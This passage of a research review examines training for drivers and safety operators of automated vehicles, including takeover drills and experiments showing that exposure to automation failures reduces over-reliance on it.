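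Ebadi and Roberts also claim that the course did not make drivers oversensitive, because those who took it did not intervene in the three scenes that needed no takeover. (Their sentence reporting this has a stray negative that reverses its meaning, but their conclusion is clear.) However, those scenes contained no hazards, so nothing in them would have prompted a needless override. A scene in which the car braked late but safely would have been a better test.

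The Federal Transit Administration's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* (2023) applies the same method to safety operators on buses with a level 4 system. The agency, which is part of the US Department of Transportation, wanted a cheap course that a bus company could adapt to its own routes. This one uses images and video from a route in Connecticut. At each of four places along it, the trainee does the following:

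- She clicks on the spot from which a hazard might emerge, such as the front edge of a parked car beside a crossing.
- She chooses whether to prepare to take over the steering, prepare to take over the speed, or simply keep monitoring.
- She watches a video of the road while also picking out red cars on another screen, which hides the road whenever she looks at it.

The researchers had hoped to test the course on 20 bus operators, but none were available, so they used 14 federal employees. Half took the course and half saw slides about a Cadillac's driver assistance features. The share of correct responses rose from 41.7% to 94% among those who took the course, and from 48.8% to 50% among those who saw the slides. Each group had seven people with twelve scores each, so the second group's improvement was one extra correct response.

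Participants trained and were tested on a laptop, without driving, and the final test used the same four places as the course. The largest gain, 89 percentage points, was in the red-car task, which participants failed if they looked away from the road for more than two seconds, or at all where a hazard might be hidden. Before the course, they seem to have been told only to monitor the road safely. The course then taught them the two-second rule, which is sensible for an operator to know, but some of the gain must come from learning how the researchers scored the task.

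The choice between steering, speed and monitoring had a similar weakness. Braking switches off the automation on these buses, so preparing to take over the speed was always a correct answer, and the trainers told trainees this at the end of that part of the course. Anyone who remembered it could get full marks in the final test without looking at the road scene. The format also gave trainees no way to show that they could recognise when the automation did not need their help. A course for this job needs to teach restraint as well, because a safety operator who brakes needlessly may throw standing passengers to the floor.

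### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

It is harder to get people to act on a lesson in a real vehicle, after the automation has worked well for a while. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this for Volvo on a track in Sweden. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. For 30 minutes, each supervised a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved to reveal either a full rubbish bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car.

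For 76 of the drivers, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The percentage excludes the other 30 participants because they were in an earlier experiment in which the car braked by itself.

All 76 drivers had received instruction. Sixteen received detailed written guidance, and the other 60 attended a classroom session about a week before the drive, with slides, written material and videos of what a good driver would do. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), which reanalysed the same drives, reports that the instruction told drivers to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever needed. Its examples of situations requiring action included objects in the lane. The drivers had therefore learned about both the system's limits and their own responsibility, and the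 instruction had covered almost exactly the situation they then faced.

The obstacle came into full view about three seconds before impact, but the drivers could also have seen it about eight seconds earlier as they came over a crest. Reminders to watch the road kept their eyes forward. Half of those who had attended the classroom session also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Some drivers without that requirement hit the obstacle without ever touching the wheel.

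Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. (These percentages fit 22 crashes better than 21, perhaps because one more driver hit the object while looking elsewhere.) Of the drivers who avoided the object, 85% said they had realised they needed to act, though some realised late.

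The drivers who crashed had seen the bag but did not suspect that the car would not brake. A driver who has learned in the classroom that the system may not detect objects in its lane still has to conclude on the track that it has not detected this particular bag, 60 metres ahead. She has about three seconds to do so, after half an hour in which the car has handled everything. A quiz on the day of the drive would probably not have identified the drivers who were about to crash.

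They could probably have steered or braked in time if something had prompted them. In related experiments, drivers of a more automated version received a takeover request before the same event, and none of them crashed. The comparison isn't exact because those drivers had a different job, but it makes clumsiness an unlikely explanation for the crashes.

The experiment shows that clear instructions and eyes on the road are not enough to prevent every crash. It doesn't show whether the instruction helped, because every group that faced an obstacle the car ignored had received it. Some, all or none of the drivers who avoided a crash may have done so because of it.

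Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed, but the drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just hit a balloon car without braking has an obvious reason to say she trusted the automation to handle it. Behaviour before the event is better evidence. In an earlier analysis they describe, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. These drivers were looking at the right moment, but they may have been supervising poorly for some time before it. A trainer could use gaze recordings to look for such drivers before anything goes wrong.

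This is compatible with DeGuzman's simulator results. Her responsibility video reduced long glances at another task, and the conflicts in her simulator came with earlier cues that an attentive driver could use. The Volvo drivers were already watching the road and still misjudged what the car would do. A lesson may well get drivers to watch the road more without correcting that misjudgement, which is one reason some trainers want drivers to experience a failure as well as hear about it.

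### A minimum standard for private drivers

Human factors researchers have still called for a minimum standard of training for drivers of partly automated cars, based on experience in aviation. Airlines introduced automation to prevent crashes, and it prevented some, but pilots began to make new kinds of mistakes. In 1988 a crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The aircraft's warning system wasn't working, and 14 people died. Other crews could not work out what the automation was doing or struggled to take back control.

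Airlines first responded to automation by writing longer manuals. A Boeing 727 manual from 1970 had 342 pages, and by 2019 the one for an Airbus A320 had about 2,700. When that proved inadequate, airlines began to teach pilots how automation behaves, how people's attention drifts when they use it, and how it changes the job of flying. Some pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement had "turn-it-off training", a direct lesson in overriding it.

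Advocates want similar training for drivers, covering which functions a car has, how to tell which are on, and how mud on a sensor can disable one. Drivers would learn that their vigilance drops after 15 to 20 minutes and that people overestimate how well they can take over in a hurry. They would also learn that the car cannot drive itself for any length of time and that they will probably be held responsible for whatever happens.

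Such a syllabus covers the system's modes as well as its limits and the driver's responsibility, because teaching the last two doesn't necessarily cover modes. Some systems can switch themselves off, or pass control to a function that does less, with only a small change on the dashboard. A conscientious driver who knows what the cameras miss may still wrongly think that the car is steering, because she doesn't know what the dashboard symbol means.

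The advocates don't expect anyone to memorise every limit, because even the engineers don't know some of them and a software update can change how a car behaves. One limit they do mention is a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead swerves round it, the situation that caught out the Volvo drivers.

They also have an argument for making the standard common to all manufacturers. People rent and borrow cars, often with no time to read anything, so in an unfamiliar car they are protected mainly by what they learned from the maker of their own. Each company therefore depends on its competitors to train drivers properly and gains little from training them well itself, which is a fair reason for a regulator to step in.

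The aviation evidence is weaker than it looks. US airline crash rates fell to very low levels in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the new training spread. Advocates note that the rate had not dropped promptly when warning systems were introduced, or while advanced autopilots spread through the fleet. But the fall may have had other causes, and it's hard to separate them over such a long period. Airlines also select their pilots and have them fly with a colleague, whereas a private driver would more likely take one lesson and then drive alone for years.

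Driver education is a discouraging precedent. Courses in American high schools gradually disappeared, partly because studies found that teenagers who took them crashed about as often as those who didn't. Advocates of training drivers to use automation reply that most teenage crashes involve aggressive driving or alcohol, which lessons do little to change, whereas automation creates misunderstandings that lessons might correct. Some drivers do have such misunderstandings. In one survey, 11% said they would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film with a highway driving system switched on. Telling these drivers plainly that they are still driving could help a good deal.

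There is no widely agreed standard for training people to use driving automation. China issued guidelines on user training in 2025, after several fatal crashes involving the technology. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review on the UK government's website, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and of what the systems could do. Drivers of level 2 cars were often unsure how much control they had, which affected their sense of when to intervene. They also often overestimated how well the systems would cope with bad conditions and complex traffic. These findings are good evidence that drivers need teaching, but they don't show which course regulators should require.

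The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), an American research charity, says training can improve drivers' understanding of these systems, but little is known about which features of the training make it effective. If a rule required only a short quiz at the point of sale, the quiz would mainly test the kind of knowledge that the Volvo drivers had received a week before they crashed. A test of drivers' behaviour would cover more of what matters, but someone would have to provide the cars or simulators and pay for the examiners.

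Voluntary training can work only if drivers choose to take it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) tested offering it in the car, where drivers could apply it immediately. The researchers made sure traffic was light and started lessons only where they considered it safe, such as on straight stretches with no merging vehicles. They measured whether drivers engaged with the lessons but did not establish whether the lessons worked. A car sold to the public would have to identify safe moments on its own, in ordinary traffic, while teaching its driver to watch the road.

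## Practising the handover

A driver who knows her car's limits and accepts responsibility for it still has to work the controls when she takes over. In a handover drill, drivers repeat the steps until they can do them quickly, much as learners repeat "mirror, signal, manoeuvre". The main experiments on these drills concern level 3 cars, so the sequence begins with a takeover request.

### How far the car travels

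A drill can include only what the driver has time to do after the request to take over. At 120 km/h, about the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car travels 200 metres during a six-second time budget.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled takeover times from 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean times in the 520 cases they analysed ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The table converts that average, and some results from single experiments, into distances travelled at a steady 120 km/h.

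| Time from the request | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, light traffic, no side task | 2.58 | 86 m |
| Average across the pooled studies | 2.72 | 91 m |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, no side task | 3.52 | 117 m |
| Older drivers who had been reading | 4.33 | 144 m |
| Six-second time budget | 6 | 200 m |
| Ten-second time budget | 10 | 333 m |

A car braking hard at 7 m/s² on a dry road needs about another 79 metres to stop from this speed. A driver who starts braking after 2.72 seconds would stop with about 30 metres to spare. A driver who takes longer than roughly 3.6 seconds can no longer stop in time and has to steer round the obstacle. The young drivers in heavy traffic averaged 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17, so many of them would have started braking too late to stop, and a free lane is hardest to find in heavy traffic. Takeover times also have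 a long tail on the slow side, so the average understates how long the slowest drivers take.

These times don't necessarily apply to other situations. The older drivers who had been reading faced no urgent hazard and would presumably have responded faster if they'd had only six seconds. Across the pooled studies, drivers given more time took longer to respond but took over better. Times measured in simulators may also differ from those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, though those drivers were probably more practised than most owners.

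Speed alone is a poor target for a drill, because a driver can take over quickly by braking so abruptly that the vehicle behind has trouble responding, as Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They gave 57 drivers in a simulator seven seconds to take over and tried to predict how well each takeover would go. Awareness of the situation helped to predict quick reactions, but spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds what the situation demands, generally did more to predict the quality of the takeover. They did not train anyone, but their result suggests that drilling the physical movements may help, because a driver who doesn't have to think about the pedals has more attention left for the traffic.

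In *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Yao (2021) found a similar trade-off between speed and quality in a simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. When the system failed suddenly and gave drivers almost no time, they responded faster than when it warned them that it was reaching the end of its permitted conditions, but they steered worse. In another experiment, the car slowed down by itself after issuing the request. This didn't change how quickly drivers took over, but they had more time left before reaching the hazard, and they braked less. Manufacturers can therefore give drivers more time without training them.

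### A checklist for a minute's notice

Shaw and colleagues designed their sequence for drivers who get about a minute's notice, as they might when a motorway exit is coming up. Its name, CHAT, stands for "check, assess, take over":

1. The driver checks herself, then looks for hazards, in all the mirrors and in the blind spot. She may have moved her seat or have a laptop on her knees.
2. She assesses her position, the road, the situation and her next step, such as getting into the lane for the exit.
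3. Only then does she take over the steering wheel and pedals.

The course teaches both the steps and the reasons for them. Drivers who have learned only the reasons may take too long to work out what to do. They may also recite a memorised list in a situation it doesn't fit if they don't know the reasons behind it. Shaw and colleagues wanted drivers to have something as quick to recall as the checklists pilots use in emergencies, and to understand it well enough to adapt it. They also expected that a car's display could one day prompt drivers with the same word.

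The training was a 15-minute slideshow narrated by an actor. The first half explained the levels of automation, what a level 3 car can do and what its driver remains responsible for. The second half introduced CHAT and then showed a takeover viewed from above. Trainees looked for the vehicles they would need to check, then heard a commentary on what they should have found. The course tested included no time at the wheel, so trainees mostly learned about CHAT rather than practising it.

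The test involved 24 experienced drivers, mostly staff and postgraduates at the University of Nottingham. Eleven watched the slideshow, and 13 read a manual modelled on Tesla's. Everyone then practised driving for five minutes on an empty road, taking over from the automation once. In the main drive, the simulated car drove itself along a dual carriageway for about ten minutes while most participants used their phones or laptops or read books. They then had to take control, change lanes and leave at the next exit.

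Drivers who had watched the slideshow averaged 47 mirror checks between switching on the automation and taking back control, compared with 16.8 among those who had read the manual. About 22 of the 30 extra checks came before the takeover request. Drivers were told in the slideshow that they were responsible for the car throughout and should keep track of the traffic and the route, which is more than SAE asks of a level 3 driver. That message may explain most of the extra checking. The three steps apply after the request. In the minute between the request and taking control, slideshow viewers averaged 9.2 checks and manual readers 1.0.

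A car driving aggressively close behind was visible in those mirrors. Ten of the 11 CHAT drivers saw it, compared with three of the 13 manual readers. The car dropped back as soon as drivers took control, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing it would have helped anyone avoid a collision.

CHAT drivers also first glanced at the road sooner, an average of 7.3 seconds after the request, compared with 21.3 seconds for manual readers. They put their side task away 1.8 seconds after that glance, compared with 11.2 seconds for manual readers. Five CHAT drivers and three manual readers weren't busy with anything when the request came, but this probably doesn't explain the difference in glance times. If those drivers counted as looking up at once, the rest must have averaged about 13 and 28 seconds, still a gap of more than 14 seconds.

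Once drivers had control, Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how steadily they kept their lane, how much they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. The CHAT drivers waited longer between their last mirror check and the start of the lane change (4.3 seconds, against just over two). Shaw and colleagues took this as a sign of caution, but it also meant that the drivers had less recent information about the next lane when they began to move. However, the CHAT drivers were more likely to keep glancing at the mirrors as they changed lanes.

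It isn't surprising that the driving itself did not improve, since the slideshow taught no steering or braking, both groups had already practised a takeover, and leaving a dual carriageway with a minute's notice is not hard. In an earlier experiment by the Nottingham team, drivers used a simulated level 3 car for a week of commuting. On the first day they swerved noticeably in the ten seconds after taking control, but they became steadier over the week. They also stayed with their side tasks longer each day and spent less time working out what was around them.

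With repetition, these drivers got better at handling the car but worse at checking their surroundings. They could feel the car swerve and correct it next time, but skipping a mirror check usually had no consequences. Including the checks as set steps in the drill is meant to keep drivers from skipping them.

CHAT would have to be shorter to fit a smaller time budget. The drivers who had learned it took about nine seconds, on average, to look up and finish with their side tasks. With a six-second budget they would no doubt have hurried, but they would still have run out of time before making most of the checks, because nobody can carefully assess eight things in that time.

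### Repetition with six or ten seconds' notice

Wang, Wang and colleagues gave drivers much tighter time budgets in a 2026 simulator experiment, *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. They recruited 48 people in China who had held a licence for less than a year, with an average age of 22, and divided them into three groups of 16. Every participant had a 30-minute introduction and a practice drive with one takeover request.

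The baseline group received only basic instructions for using the automation. A second group also had lessons in what Wang and colleagues call knowledge and attitude. In these lessons, participants discussed recent crashes, learned what level 3 cars can't do and that demanding side tasks slow a takeover, and studied the driver's legal liability under Chinese law. The third group took the full Knowledge–Attitude–Practice programme, which consists of the same lessons followed by practice.

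The practice used a three-step sequence:

1. The driver drops the side task and scans the key areas around the car.
2. She switches off the automation, either by braking or steering or by pressing a button.
3. She keeps watching the traffic and chooses what to do next, such as braking, accelerating or changing lanes.

Drivers practised the takeover four times, and after each attempt they heard how quickly and accurately they had responded. They took control first and then chose a manoeuvre, whereas CHAT drivers plan their next move before touching the controls. Planning first does little harm with a minute's notice, but with six seconds, a car that can no longer cope keeps heading towards the obstacle while the driver plans.

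In the test, the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h in the middle lane while the driver worked on a screen. A spoken request then announced roadworks or dense fog six or ten seconds ahead. For some takeovers the screen task was arithmetic, which drivers could pause at any time, and for others it was a memory task that presented new numbers at a fixed pace. Each driver did four takeovers.

Adding practice to the lessons made no detectable difference to how quickly drivers took over. Drivers who had practised took over 0.82 seconds sooner than the baseline group, and those who had received only the lessons took over 0.85 seconds sooner. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in 0.82 seconds. A driver who starts to brake hard 27 metres too late to stop will still be doing about 70 km/h when she reaches the obstacle.

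This fits DeGuzman and Donmez's finding that a video about responsibility led to earlier takeovers. It also means a driving school shouldn't credit its simulator sessions with faster responses until it has compared them with the lesson alone.

### What happened before the request

Some of the improvement may have come from where drivers were looking in the minutes before the request. Compared with the baseline group, drivers who had only the lessons spent 14.6 percentage points less of their time looking at the side task, and those who had also practised spent 22.8 points less. Both trained groups also looked at the road ahead more. A driver who is already watching the road when the request comes has less to do, so she may respond sooner without being any quicker at switching tasks. Wang and colleagues did not adjust the reaction times for where drivers had been looking, so we don't know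 how much of the 0.8 seconds this explains.

On a real road, this extra watching could help drivers see trouble early. But people buy level 3 cars partly so they can do other things while travelling, and the drivers who had practised completed significantly less of their side task than the other two groups. A commuter who wants to finish her emails may not keep watching the road as much outside a study.

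Practice seemed to improve lane-keeping slightly after the request. Drivers who had practised stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of their lane than the baseline group, a small difference that was only just significant. Drivers who had only the lessons did not differ significantly from either group. Wang and colleagues also conclude that practice beat the lessons on this measure, but their statistical results don't support that. Practice had no detectable effect on how hard drivers braked, and the paper does not report collisions as an outcome.

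They also reported that practice widened the area drivers scanned before the request, but only during the arithmetic task. Even that result is hard to trust, because the numbers are inconsistent. On their scale, practice widened the scan by 0.21 compared with the lessons alone, and the lessons widened it by 0.19 compared with the baseline. Practice should therefore have widened it by about 0.40 compared with the baseline, but the paper gives 0.10. The drivers who had practised looked significantly more at their mirrors, though the increase was less than half a percentage point of their time. The share of time they spent looking at the roadside or the sky, which were counted as one category, was 8.7 points higher than in the baseline group.

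The clearest benefit of practice over lessons was that takeovers felt easier. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, drivers who had practised rated them 2.4 points lower than the baseline group did and 1.6 points lower than those who had only the lessons. Their heart rates also rose slightly less than those of the baseline group. If practice does leave drivers with more spare capacity, it could help in more complicated traffic. But these drivers had just done four extra takeovers in the same simulator, so the test was bound to feel more familiar.

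### One long session or several short ones

A driving school that offers a drill has to decide whether to fit all the practice into one day. People often learn and remember skills better when they spread out the practice, and Yao tested whether this applies to handovers. In her sequence, the simplest of the three, drivers who heard the request were to calm down, check around carefully, and then take over safely and smoothly.

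Telling drivers to "calm down" gives them a moment to look before they act. In another of Yao's experiments, some drivers said they had instinctively put their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake when the request came, and she warns that drivers may act before they understand the situation.

Yao recruited 45 people, most of them young, and had usable driving data from 43. One group had a training session on each of three consecutive days, another had all three sessions on the last of those days, and a third had no training. Everyone took the same simulator test before the training, just after it and a week later. Participants played Tetris while the car drove itself at 60 to 80 km/h, until a beep signalled them to take over because of roadworks, a broken-down car or a car cutting in.

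Yao found no significant effect of training on takeover time, and suggested that responding to a request is partly instinctive, so training can't speed it up. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. But the two courses gave drivers different reasons to hurry. The Chinese drivers in Wang's study heard about crashes and legal liability, while Yao told hers to stay calm and said they didn't need to watch the road during automated driving.

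Yao reported better steering among the trained drivers, whose largest steering movements were smaller than those of the untrained group. Training over three days rather than one made no significant difference. The evidence that the drill caused the better steering is weak. The comparison averages all three tests, including the one drivers took before any training. If the drill had worked, the trained groups should have improved more than the untrained group from the first test to the later ones, but Yao found no significant evidence that they did (p = 0.47).

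All three groups, including the untrained drivers, kept their lane better on the second test. Yao thinks the drivers may have learned so much from repeating the same test scenes that the improvement hid any effect of the drill. The study could barely detect whether the drill works, so it can't show how best to space the sessions. For now, a trainer may as well choose whichever timetable more people will complete.

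### The value of a first takeover

Yao's untrained drivers improved without taking a course. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems reported in 2017 that familiarising drivers with takeover requests affects both how well they take over and how much they trust the automation. Shaw, Wang and Yao all gave their comparison groups at least one practice takeover before the test, so their "untrained" drivers had already had some training, and the experiments measured only what a course added to it.

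None of these experiments included a group without any practice, so the courses look less effective than they would compared with no preparation. Most private drivers will be unprepared when they meet their first takeover request, on a real road and perhaps at 120 km/h. The drivers in the Nottingham commuting experiment swerved most on their first day. One supervised takeover in an empty car park or a dealer's simulator might therefore provide much of the benefit of a longer course at much lower cost. This is only a reasonable guess, because there was no unpractised group for comparison.

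### Putting a drill together

A trainer could borrow from all three programmes, for example to prepare owners of a level 3 car that gives at least ten seconds' notice of a handover on a motorway.

1. She times the sequence against the shortest notice the car gives, with a trainee who is slower than average. If it takes 12 seconds, she removes steps until it fits.
2. She names the places to look, such as the road ahead, the mirror on the side of the likely lane change and the blind spot. "Check around carefully" leaves a flustered driver to decide what that means.
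3. She gives trainees something absorbing to do before the request, and sometimes a task they can't pause. Wang and colleagues found wider scanning only when drivers could set their own pace, and a phone call doesn't always allow that.
4. She varies what happens after the request. In some runs braking is enough, in others the driver must change lanes, and in a few the next lane is occupied. Otherwise trainees may learn to swerve left whenever they hear the tone.
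5. She gives feedback on what they looked at as well as on how fast they were. A trainee who hears only her reaction time will try to beat it, and the easiest way to do so is to grab the wheel without looking.
6. She tests them in scenes they have not practised, and compares them with people who had the lesson but not the drill.

Safety operators need to practise a different version of the handover. They are supposed to be watching the road already, often with their hands close to the wheel, so they don't have to put away a laptop first. Practising the physical part is still useful, especially learning how hard they must press or turn to take control from a particular prototype. However, they will often have to take over without being prompted.

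### Every repetition starts with a request

In all three programmes, the system detected that it had reached a limit and alerted the driver. None of the programmes tested whether drivers would override the car unprompted, and the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view had no such alert.

Some of what drivers learned might carry over, since looking at the road more during automated driving gives them a better chance of spotting a hazard the car has missed. Wang and colleagues say better scanning is essential for detecting silent failures early, but they acknowledge that their experiment could not test whether it helped. The CHAT drivers' extra mirror checks are less relevant here because mirrors don't show the stopped lorry ahead.

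A drill could even make unprompted overrides less likely, because each repetition gives the trainee another experience of a car that requests a takeover in time. After a single drive in which the automation handed over as planned, the manual readers in Shaw and colleagues' experiment trusted it more and were keener to use it. The CHAT drivers' trust did not change, so a lesson about the driver's role may offset the effect. But the Nottingham commuters had also been told what was expected of them, and they were checking less after a few days of requests that came on time. To find out whether trainees would step in unasked, a trainer has to include runs in which the driver needs to take over but the car gives no signal.

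## Letting trainees see the automation fail

A trainer can warn trainees that the automation sometimes fails, or make it fail while they are relying on it. Making it fail requires a simulator or a test track, so it is worth doing only if it achieves more than a warning. Warnings alone have worked poorly, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

The most detailed tests of failure exposure come from the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who had engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft. The task is very different from driving, but it let the researchers record what people check when they work with automation, which is much harder to do in a car.

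### A spacecraft that mostly runs itself

The students supervised a life-support system that kept a cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within set limits. It ran on its own until something broke, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before they ordered the repair.

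Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers therefore had a log of everything a student looked up, which Skitka lacked in her flying task. Students also had to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking the aid took time from other work.

Sometimes the aid missed a fault and raised no alarm, and a student who didn't notice the fault either made an omission error. At other times it raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and a student who ordered the recommended repair made a commission error. On the road, a car that keeps driving towards a stopped lorry is like an aid that has missed a fault, while one that starts to move into an occupied lane is more like an aid that has given a wrong diagnosis.

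### Missed faults in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared students who had seen a diagnostic aid miss faults with students who had only heard that it might. The experimenters recruited 24 students and excluded one from the analysis for ignoring the procedure for detecting faults. Everyone first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the others.

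The students who experienced the aid's misses also had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how they had done. This feedback matters for anyone copying the method, because a trainee who doesn't notice a miss will otherwise think the aid worked perfectly. It also makes the comparison slightly less clear, since some of the benefit may have come from the feedback.

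The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure in the test | Saw missed faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute when all seemed well | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 18.2% | 80% |
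| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The 80% figure is uncertain because two of the 23 students are unaccounted for. The percentages imply that 2 of 11 students overlooked the first unannounced fault after failure exposure, against 8 of 10 after a warning, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain the missing two. If both had been warned and had caught the fault, the figure would drop to 67%, still much higher than in the group exposed to failures.

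By the second unannounced fault, the gap had nearly closed, because the students who had only heard a warning had now missed a fault themselves. One failure on the job seems to have taught them about as much as two in training. Failure exposure may therefore teach operators nothing they wouldn't eventually learn from experience, but it does so where mistakes do little harm, whereas the first failure a driver meets on a motorway may kill someone.

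The lesson was also narrow, because the students with failure exposure learned that the aid could miss a fault but apparently not that it could misdiagnose one. By the time it gave a wrong diagnosis, they had seen it miss four faults, two in training and two in the test, including the one immediately before. They still followed the wrong diagnosis as often as the other students did.

How thoroughly students had checked earlier diagnoses predicted whether they would fall for the wrong one. Those who rejected it had looked up 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How closely students watched the system in quiet periods didn't predict which group they would be in. Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to include failures of every function the automation performs.

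### Wrong diagnoses in training

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had produced the opposite pattern. Some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others only received a warning. According to Bahner and colleagues, the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but when the aid reported no fault, they looked up no more readings than the others did. The second result deserves less weight because it came from an exploratory analysis. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

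Distrust can spread from one function of a system to another, as it did in a 1996 study by Muir and Moray that Bahner and colleagues cite. Although distrust limited to one function mostly means more work for a trainer, Bahner and colleagues regard it as partly a good thing, because an operator who doubts only what deserves doubt has well-judged trust.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested a much smaller exposure to failure, a single wrong diagnosis. All 88 students had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand and had been told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, before getting the last one wrong. The researchers told everyone to expect a longer session than they would get, so that nobody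 could guess when it was about to end.

| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The combined difference, which is what people usually quote, is statistically significant. But nearly all of it comes from students who faced the second wrong diagnosis within about half an hour of the first. After two hours, the two groups differed by one student. There were too few students to tell whether the benefit lasted.

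The checking records are more reassuring. Students who had experienced the early failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The researchers found no sign that this gap shrank during the two-hour sessions. Trust among the students who saw the failure dropped sharply and then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as it returned. A trainer who used trust ratings to decide when to repeat a course might therefore call people back too early.

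Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported these results again, alongside another experiment, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The two papers describe the same 88 students, so they count as one piece of evidence for failure exposure.

### Checking without taking it in

Wrong advice seems to do more harm than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a flawless aid in another process-control simulation, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Both failures reduced accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it much more. People whose advice disappeared also took longer. Wickens and colleagues did not test failure exposure, and the remedy they propose is a design change that makes the automation indicate when it is less confident.

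People given wrong advice must find a reason to reject it, rather than work out an answer themselves as they would with no advice. The other experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows that people can look at that reason and still miss it. Of its 56 students, 42 used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid got one wrong, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault.

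Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked up every reading they needed to catch the error. Students who caught it spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, but those who followed the aid took no longer than they had when its diagnoses were correct. They seem to have kept looking up readings after they had stopped paying attention to them.

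In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers paused the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't looked up all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have adjusted their memories to fit their decision, but the timings from the other experiment make inattention more likely. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

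Skitka had concluded that people follow wrong directives mainly because they don't check. The Berlin logs only partly support this conclusion, since many of the students did check. It was rare for students to actively discount the evidence, as she had thought.

This makes glance counts less useful to trainers. A driver can look up every two seconds, as instructed, and still not notice that the lorry ahead has stopped. The Volvo drivers who hit the rubbish bag while looking at it may have had the same problem, or they may have seen it clearly and expected the car to brake.

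### The claim that training cannot prevent it

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In 2012, Manzey, who co-wrote that paper, concluded with his Berlin colleagues that experiencing failures "may provide an effective countermeasure".

These experiments support the pessimistic statement about instructions. All the students were told that the aid could fail. Among those who received only this warning, 80% missed the first unannounced fault in one experiment, and 18 of 42 followed the first wrong diagnosis in another.

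In the Berlin results, errors became less common after trainees saw the automation fail, but they did not disappear. Omission errors, in which students overlooked an unannounced fault, fell from 80% to 18.2% (2 of 11 students) after they had seen two such faults in training. Commission errors, in which students followed a wrong diagnosis, fell from 20.4% to 4.5% (2 of 44) after they had already encountered one wrong diagnosis. These results are consistent with the statement that training cannot prevent such errors if "prevented" means eliminated, but they contradict it if it means that no training makes a difference.

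Students who had met missed faults went on accepting the aid's diagnoses, which suggests that they had not simply worked out what the experimenters were doing. Someone who has just seen an aid fail in a laboratory may guess that the researchers have planted more failures and start looking for them, but that should have made the students suspicious of everything the aid did. Wariness based on such a guess might not carry over to a motorway, where nobody plants failures.

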